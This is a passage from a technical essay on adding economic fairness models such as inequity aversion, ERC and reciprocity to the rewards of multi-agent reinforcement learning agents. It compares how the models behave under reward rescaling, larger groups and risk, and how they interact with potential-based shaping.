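| Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, average | 0.331 | 0.467 |
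| Charness and Rabin's estimate, without misbehaviour | 0.424 | −0.023 |

An agent with the average parameters from the meta-analysis defects against a cooperator in Test 1, because its β is below 0.4, and refuses the larger payoffs in Test 2, because its α is above 0.25. An agent with Charness and Rabin's estimates cooperates in Test 1 and accepts the larger payoffs in Test 2.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared a much larger set of formulas. In their experiment, people chose between two allocations for themselves and another person, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. This gives 625 possible games, many more than earlier studies used. The researchers fitted 526 utility functions, which combined altruism, envy and guilt with features such as payoff ratios, minimum and maximum payoffs, and curved responses. One example is

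U_i = vπ_i^q + wπ_j^q − α·max(π_j − π_i, 0)^q − β·max(π_i − π_j, 0)^q,

where v is the weight on one's own payoff and w the weight on the other's. (They write the exponent q as γ.)

The selected function has seven parameters. According to its estimates, most people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but weight their own about nine times as heavily. People disliked being ahead more than being behind, which reverses Fehr and Schmidt's ordering. They also responded more than proportionally to larger payoffs for others and to larger gaps, and more of them had antisocial preferences than earlier studies suggested. Participants who had to predict other people's choices initially expected envy to be stronger than guilt, the opposite of what the choices showed.

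The separate weights in such a function need careful interpretation. When q is 1, these two sets of weights produce exactly the same choices:

| | Own payoff v | Other's payoff w | Envy α | Guilt β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without altruism | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| With altruism | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both sets of weights give player i a utility of 0.6π_i + 0.4π_j when ahead and 1.2π_i − 0.2π_j when behind. Without curvature, no two-player experiment could show which set is correct, or whether envy is stronger than guilt. Stanley and colleagues can separate the weights only because their function is curved.

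The separate altruism term probably doesn't explain their reversed ordering, though. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no such term, so altruism appears in it as more guilt and less envy. Translating the new estimates into that formula should make guilt exceed envy by even more, as long as the curvature is mild. The participants also met the same partners repeatedly and sometimes swapped roles, so some choices may reflect a partner's earlier behavior.

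### What a designer can take from human estimates

The weight people put on another person's payoff is better measured when they are ahead than when they are behind. The three estimates of the weight when ahead in the table above lie between about 0.3 and 0.45. The weight when behind is much less certain and may not be negative, perhaps because some studies measured it in games where anger could also affect people's choices. In groups of three or more, good evidence shows that people care about those with low payoffs, but how much they care about the total payoff depends on who takes part in the experiment. A designer who wants agents to act like people would do better to copy a mix of types than to give every agent the average weights.

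Choices also show only the ratios between weights. If someone's weights on their own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt all double, they still rank every pair of options the same way. Stanley and colleagues had to add a small penalty on large weights because their fitting procedure often failed to converge without one.

Fixing the weight on own payoff at 1 solves this for Fehr and Schmidt's function but not for ERC, whose ratio b/a depends on the unit of payoff. If an agent's reward counts apples, no experiment can establish whether an apple corresponds to a cent or to ten dollars. A formula has the same problem if its own-payoff term grows in proportion to the payoff but its gap term grows more than in proportion to the gap.

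Even when the units match, laboratory money differs from an agent's reward in ways that affect sharing. In most dictator games, dictators divide money the experimenter has just given them. When Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had dictators earn the money in a quiz and kept their choices secret even from the experimenters, 92 percent gave nothing when the sum was $10 and 97 percent when it was $40. Apples that an agent has to find and collect seem closer to earned money than to a gift.

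Bargaining beforehand can also change people's choices in distribution games. When Fehr and colleagues had economics students play an ultimatum game first, support for the option with the largest total payoff fell by 15 percentage points in the poor-chooser game and by 25 in the costly-transfer variant. They suggest that bargaining leads people to see each other as opponents.

Ending up 10 marks behind in an experiment doesn't make a participant poor, because participants also have wealth outside the laboratory, and they may know nothing about each other's. In hypothetical choices collected by Brañas-Garza, dictators gave less than 10 percent of the money to recipients they knew nothing about and 62 percent to recipients they knew were poor. An agent's reward usually covers everything it can gain or lose, so a gap in rewards means more than a gap in laboratory earnings. Human estimates can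 suggest a starting ratio between the weights, but the designer has to set their scale by checking which trade-offs the agent accepts in its own environment.

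## What each term needs, and how it can go wrong

A designer who adds one of these formulas to a reward also needs to know how it behaves when the rewards, the group or the available actions change. The table uses the two-player example for ERC and leaves θ out of Charness and Rabin's function.

| | Fehr-Schmidt | ERC | Rabin | Charness-Rabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs besides own payoff | Every other agent's payoff | Total payoff | Payoffs of the actions not taken, and beliefs | Lowest payoff and total payoff |
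| More than two agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All rewards multiplied by a constant above 1 | No change | Agent becomes more selfish | Agent becomes more selfish | No change |
| Same constant added to all rewards | No change | Choices can change | No change | No change |
| Constant added to one agent's rewards | Choices can change | Choices can change | No change | Choices can change, unless ρ = σ |
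| Test 1: cooperates with a cooperator | β ≥ 0.4 | b/a ≥ 16 | Only with the kindness term multiplied by 4 or more | ρ ≥ 0.4 |
| Test 1: cooperates with a defector | Never | Never | Never | σ ≥ 0.2 |
| Test 2: takes the larger payoffs | α ≤ 0.25 | b/a ≤ 98 | Always | σ ≥ −0.25 |

### Inputs and group size

ERC needs the least information. Ockenfels and Bolton point out that it uses only directly observable variables. A central program could send every agent the total payoff without revealing what any individual earned. Charness and Rabin's function also needs the lowest payoff, and a record of each agent's conduct if the designer includes θ.

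Fehr and Schmidt note that people can act on inequity aversion without seeing each other's final payoffs. If they know how payoffs depend on everyone's actions, they can work out the distribution any plan would produce. An agent that learns by trial and error starts without this knowledge, so the training program has to compare the payoffs for it.

The size of the group changes how well guilt protects others. Suppose a Fehr-Schmidt agent is ahead of everyone and can take 1 from another agent. Its lead over the victim grows by 2 and its lead over each of the other n − 2 agents grows by 1, which adds up to n. The theft therefore changes its utility by 1 − βn/(n − 1), and it pays whenever

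β < (n − 1)/n.

The value of β below which an agent steals is 0.5 with two agents, 0.8 with five and 0.99 with a hundred. An agent with β = 0.6 won't steal from a single partner but will steal in a group of five, because the formula averages the gaps and the victim's loss counts for less in a larger group.

By contrast, Charness and Rabin's function protects only the poorest agent against a simple transfer, and does so equally well in a group of any size. Taking 1 from the poorest agent lowers the minimum by 1 and leaves the total unchanged, so it changes the thief's utility by 1 − λ(1 + δ). Taking 1 from an agent who stays above the minimum changes neither the minimum nor the total, so the theft raises the thief's utility at any λ below 1.

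### Rescaling and shifting rewards

Multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change what Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin agents choose. This holds even when the Charness-Rabin model includes θ, as long as the same conduct still counts as misbehaviour. ERC and Rabin agents become more selfish as payoffs grow, because part of each formula doesn't grow with them.

The order in which a training program rescales rewards and computes the social term therefore matters. If it divides the sum r_i + S_i by a constant, no agent's best policy changes under any of the four formulas. If it divides the environment's rewards before computing the social term, ERC and Rabin agents become less selfish. If it divides each agent's rewards by a different number at that stage, the best policies of Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin agents can also change, because these agents now compare amounts in different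 units.

In a game of fixed length, adding the same constant to everyone's payoff affects only ERC agents. If an agent can end the game, a constant added at every step gives it a reason to prolong the game, even if it is selfish.

A constant added to one agent's payoff does more damage. Suppose A gets 3 extra in every outcome of Test 1, whatever the players do. If A cooperates, B now ends up with 3 against 6 by cooperating and with 5 against 3 by defecting. A Fehr-Schmidt player in B's position cooperates only if

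3 − 3α ≥ 5 − 2β,

which requires β to be at least 1 + 1.5α, above the limit of 1. The table gives the lowest weight at which B cooperates with a cooperating A.

| B's preference | Original payoffs | A gets 3 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt, β | 0.4 | none below 1 |
| ERC, b/a | 16 | none |
| Rabin, multiplier on the kindness term | 4 | 4 |
| Charness-Rabin with σ = 0, ρ | 0.4 | 1 |
| Charness-Rabin with σ = ρ, ρ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

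ERC fails because defecting now brings B closer to an equal share than cooperating does. Rabin's function is unaffected because it compares A's payoff with the other payoffs B could have given A, and these all include the extra 3. A player with σ = ρ adds up payoffs using the same weights whoever is ahead, so a fixed bonus can't influence the choice.

In a training program, such a constant could be a starting bonus, a fixed running cost or a handicap like the prisoner's five extra years. Rescaling each agent's rewards to its own range removes the constant from the comparison.

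### When it pays to hurt another agent

The fining beam in Harvest costs the agent that fires it 1 and takes 50 from the target. Suppose there are two agents and the one with the beam is at least 49 behind. A Fehr-Schmidt agent that is behind has a utility of (1 + α)π_i − απ_j, so a hit changes its utility by

−(1 + α) + 50α = 49α − 1.

Firing raises the agent's total reward, including the envy term, once α exceeds 1/49, or about 0.02. The average human envy weight in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis is more than 20 times as large. In general, an action that lowers the agent's own reward by c and takes d from an agent further ahead raises the total when α is above c/(d − c). If the action doesn't lower the agent's own reward, as when it stands in that agent's way, it raises the total at any positive α.

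If the agent is less than 49 behind, a hit puts it ahead, and the guilt term then reduces the benefit of firing. With a gap of g, firing increases the agent's reward when αg > 1 + β(49 − g).

| Gap before firing | Lowest α, without guilt | Lowest α, with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 49 or more | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A designer who keeps envy and drops guilt therefore gets an agent that fires over much smaller gaps.

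With five agents, each gap gets a quarter of the envy weight, so the threshold for α is about four times as high as in a two-agent game if only the target is ahead. Smoothing lowers the threshold because one hit reduces the target's smoothed reward for many steps. At a decay rate of 0.975, these reductions add up to 40 times the first one. Ignoring discounting, an agent that stays behind throughout a two-agent game would then gain by firing at any α above about 0.0005. The seven envious agents whose rewards collapsed in Commons Harvest had a far stronger incentive than they needed for firing to be worthwhile.

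Fudenberg and Levine (2010) point out in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that ERC has the same tendency. Someone with less than an equal share will pay to reduce another person's income, but how much they will pay depends on how rich the players are. With payoffs of 50 and 150, the poorer agent in the ERC example fires if b/a is above about 60. With payoffs of 500 and 1,500, the ratio has to be above about 670, because the same hit hardly changes the shares.

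A Charness-Rabin agent with σ of zero or more never gains by firing at a target that has not misbehaved, because it loses 1 and puts no negative weight on the target's payoff. If the target has misbehaved, that weight becomes σ − θ, and an agent at least 49 behind fires if the weight is below −1/49.

Charness and Rabin's estimates for people imply a weight of about −0.09, so an agent with these weights would use the beam on a misbehaving agent that is at least 41 ahead of it. This weight is too weak to make the agent give up 1 to take 5 from someone, but the beam does much more harm for each unit the agent gives up. A designer who wants the agent to withhold help without attacking can stop σ − θ from falling below zero.

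Rabin's formula depends on the target's conduct and on how much payoff the agent gives up by firing, but not on the damage. If an agent's only choice is whether to fire, holding fire has a kindness of 0 and firing has a kindness of −1, whether the beam takes 2 or 5,000, because the measure divides by the range of possible payoffs. Even against a maximally unkind target, the 1 that firing adds through the kindness term only offsets the 1 the agent loses in payoff. If a designer multiplies the kindness term by 4 to get cooperation in Test 1, the agent will also give up as much as 4 in payoff for revenge, however much or little harm the revenge does.

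### Fair chances and fair results

The economists defined their models for payoffs that are certain. Extending them to chance requires a further decision, which a training program usually makes by default. Consider a coin flip that gives one player 10 and the other nothing. Each player can expect 5 on average, as with a sure 5 each, but the result is bound to be unequal. A Fehr-Schmidt player gets 10 − 10β by winning and −10α by losing, so the flip is worth

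5 − 5(α + β).

The chances are fair even though the result is unfair. A fairness formula rewards fair results if we compute utility for each possible result and then average, and it rewards fair chances if we average each player's payoffs first and then compute utility. The table compares three ways of giving each player an average of 5.

| | Fehr-Schmidt, results | Fehr-Schmidt, chances | ERC, results | Charness-Rabin, results |
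|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each for certain | 5 | 5 | 5a | 5 |
| Coin flip: both get 10 or both get 0 | 5 | 5 | 5a | 5 |
| Coin flip: one gets 10, the other 0 | 5 − 5(α + β) | 5 | 5a − b/8 | 5 − 5(ρ − σ) |

With Charness and Rabin's estimates, the flip in the last row is worth about 3. A player who cares only about the total has ρ = σ and is indifferent to the flip.

Fudenberg and Levine show that averaging utilities can never express a concern for fair chances. They imagine someone who would rather get 8 while another person gets 5 than have both get 7. This person then faces a coin flip where heads gives them 1,000 and the other person nothing, and they choose between the same two splits for tails. They might now pick 7 each, to compensate the other person for the unfair heads result. But the average utility of the flip is half the utility of heads plus half the utility of tails. The heads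 half is the same whatever they choose, so it can't affect their choice for tails, as the independence axiom requires.

Averaging payoffs first has the opposite weakness, because it treats the two coin flips in the table the same. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under mild conditions, anyone who prefers to share good and bad luck with the other person can't judge their own gambles without considering how the outcomes relate to the other person's payoffs.

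Both concerns can coexist in a weighted mixture. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, derives one from a set of axioms. The main one says that a lottery at least as good as another in both chances and results must be at least as desirable overall. The value of a lottery is then

τ × (utility of the average payoffs) + (1 − τ) × (average utility of the results),

where τ is the weight on fair chances. (Saito writes it δ, a letter kept here for Charness and Rabin.) The unequal coin flip is now worth 5 − 5(1 − τ)(α + β). The mixture also works with Charness and Rabin's function. Saito's proof doesn't cover ERC, which lacks the linearity it requires.

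Saito's example is a man who finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and can go alone or flip a coin with his brother for it. Suppose the ticket is worth 1 and α is larger than β. He prefers the coin flip when

τ > (1 + α − β)/(α + β).

With α = 1 and β = 0.6, he flips the coin only if τ is above 0.875. No τ is high enough unless β is above 1/2, which is also the threshold for sharing in the dictator game. Even then, envy makes him less willing to flip, because losing would hurt more.

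People sometimes choose to randomise. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni let 60 people keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross or leave the decision to an even chance, and 25 percent chose the even chance. If utility is an average over results, the even chance can't be better than both of the other options. The people who chose it may have cared about fair chances, or they may have been indifferent between keeping and giving.

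### What sampling does to a social term

A learning algorithm usually computes the social term from the payoffs of each game and then averages over many games. It therefore rewards fair results in each game, whether or not the designer intended this. Suppose two agents follow the same policy, and each gets 10 or nothing by a separate coin flip. Their payoffs are equal in half the games and differ by 10 in the other half. The Fehr-Schmidt term lowers each agent's reward by an average of 2.5(α + β), although their chances are equal. With α = β = 0.5, both agents would prefer a sure 3 each to these gambles, which average 5 each.

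Comparing payoffs over a longer period brings the reward closer to measuring whether agents had fair chances. If two agents repeat the unequal coin flip 100 times and compare only their totals, the average penalty per flip falls from 5(α + β) to about 0.4(α + β), because most of the luck cancels out. Smoothed rewards have a similar effect over the steps they cover, but they can't correct for luck that lasts a whole game, such as starting next to the only patch of apples.

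To reward fair chances directly, the training program needs an estimate of each agent's expected payoff, either from the critic or from an average over many games. It can then apply the Fehr-Schmidt formula to these estimates. The ledger that Mohamed and colleagues added in Escape Room was a step toward this because it tracked returns across episodes.

An agent trained this way may not honor a fair lottery after losing it. Suppose the man with the ticket flips the coin and his brother wins. Handing over the ticket now has a utility of −α and keeping it has 1 − β, so he keeps it, even if he preferred the coin flip beforehand. A learning agent that can still act after the draw has the same incentive, so the designer has to make the result binding or include the earlier draw in the reward. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) finds related problems in choices based on Saito's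 model, where concern for fair chances can lead to preference reversals.

### Shaping rewards and social rewards

Any reward added to an agent's own can change what it learns in unintended ways. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal, but it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this sort to added rewards that lack a particular form, now called potential-based shaping.

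In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, with zero for any state that ends the game. An agent that moves from s to s′ receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 2 on the way to the goal, the agent gains 2, and it loses 2 if it turns back. A loop earns nothing. Over a whole game, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum of the extra rewards comes to −Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the starting state. This is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

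Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that starts with the potentials built into its initial estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. Shaping therefore works like a hint about which states are promising, and experience can override it.

The result also holds when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko, in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of the original game. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this by a different method and also proved the converse, that a reward term without the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game.

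A social reward term is meant to change the equilibria. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for selfish players in Test 1, and it would remain the only one under potential-based shaping. The game goes straight from its starting state to its end, so the extra reward is −Φ(s_0) whether a player cooperates or defects. The Fehr-Schmidt term subtracts 5β from a player's reward for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for mutual cooperation. This difference can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover the term. The designer therefore has no general guarantee that the new equilibria will be the intended ones.

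Rabin's kindness term can lead agents to choose an activity with a lower material payoff. Suppose two agents can spend a step either on a task that gives each of them 1, whatever they do, or on Test 1 at a tenth of its original stakes. Mutual cooperation in the small game gives each agent 0.3 plus 0.75 for kindness, a total of 1.05, so they exchange small favours instead of doing the task.

The full formula can also reward exploitation. Rabin credits Lones Smith with noticing that a player who is being unkind is happier the kinder the other player is. In Test 1, a defector gets a bonus of 0.25 on top of the 5 taken from a cooperator. The shorter formula, π_i + f̃_j f_i, turns this bonus into a penalty of 0.25. It also lowers the reward for small favours to 0.55, so the agents go back to the task.

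Fehr and Schmidt's term is never positive, so agents can't collect it as a bonus. But it can give them a reason to stop early. An agent that earns 1 per step and loses 2 per step to envy does better by ending the game if it can.

Shaping is still useful where selfish players already have a good equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it. In a stag hunt, hunting together is an equilibrium, and a potential that is higher when both agents are near the stag could lead them to it. The same applies to Test 1 when the players repeat it indefinitely with a discount factor of at least 0.5. Even selfish players then have an equilibrium in which each cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman used a "social shaping" reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, though without a proof that it preserved the equilibria, as Lu and colleagues note.

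A designer can also combine a social term with potential-based shaping. The social term changes which policies are equilibria, and shaping added to r_i + S_i helps the agents find those equilibria without changing them. This could help with the delay problem in Cleanup and Harvest, where guilt and envy worked only when their penalties came promptly. A potential based on the state of the river or the apple patches would give agents an earlier signal. As Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, the original proofs require a potential that stays fixed during training, so they don't cover one that the agents keep re-estimating.
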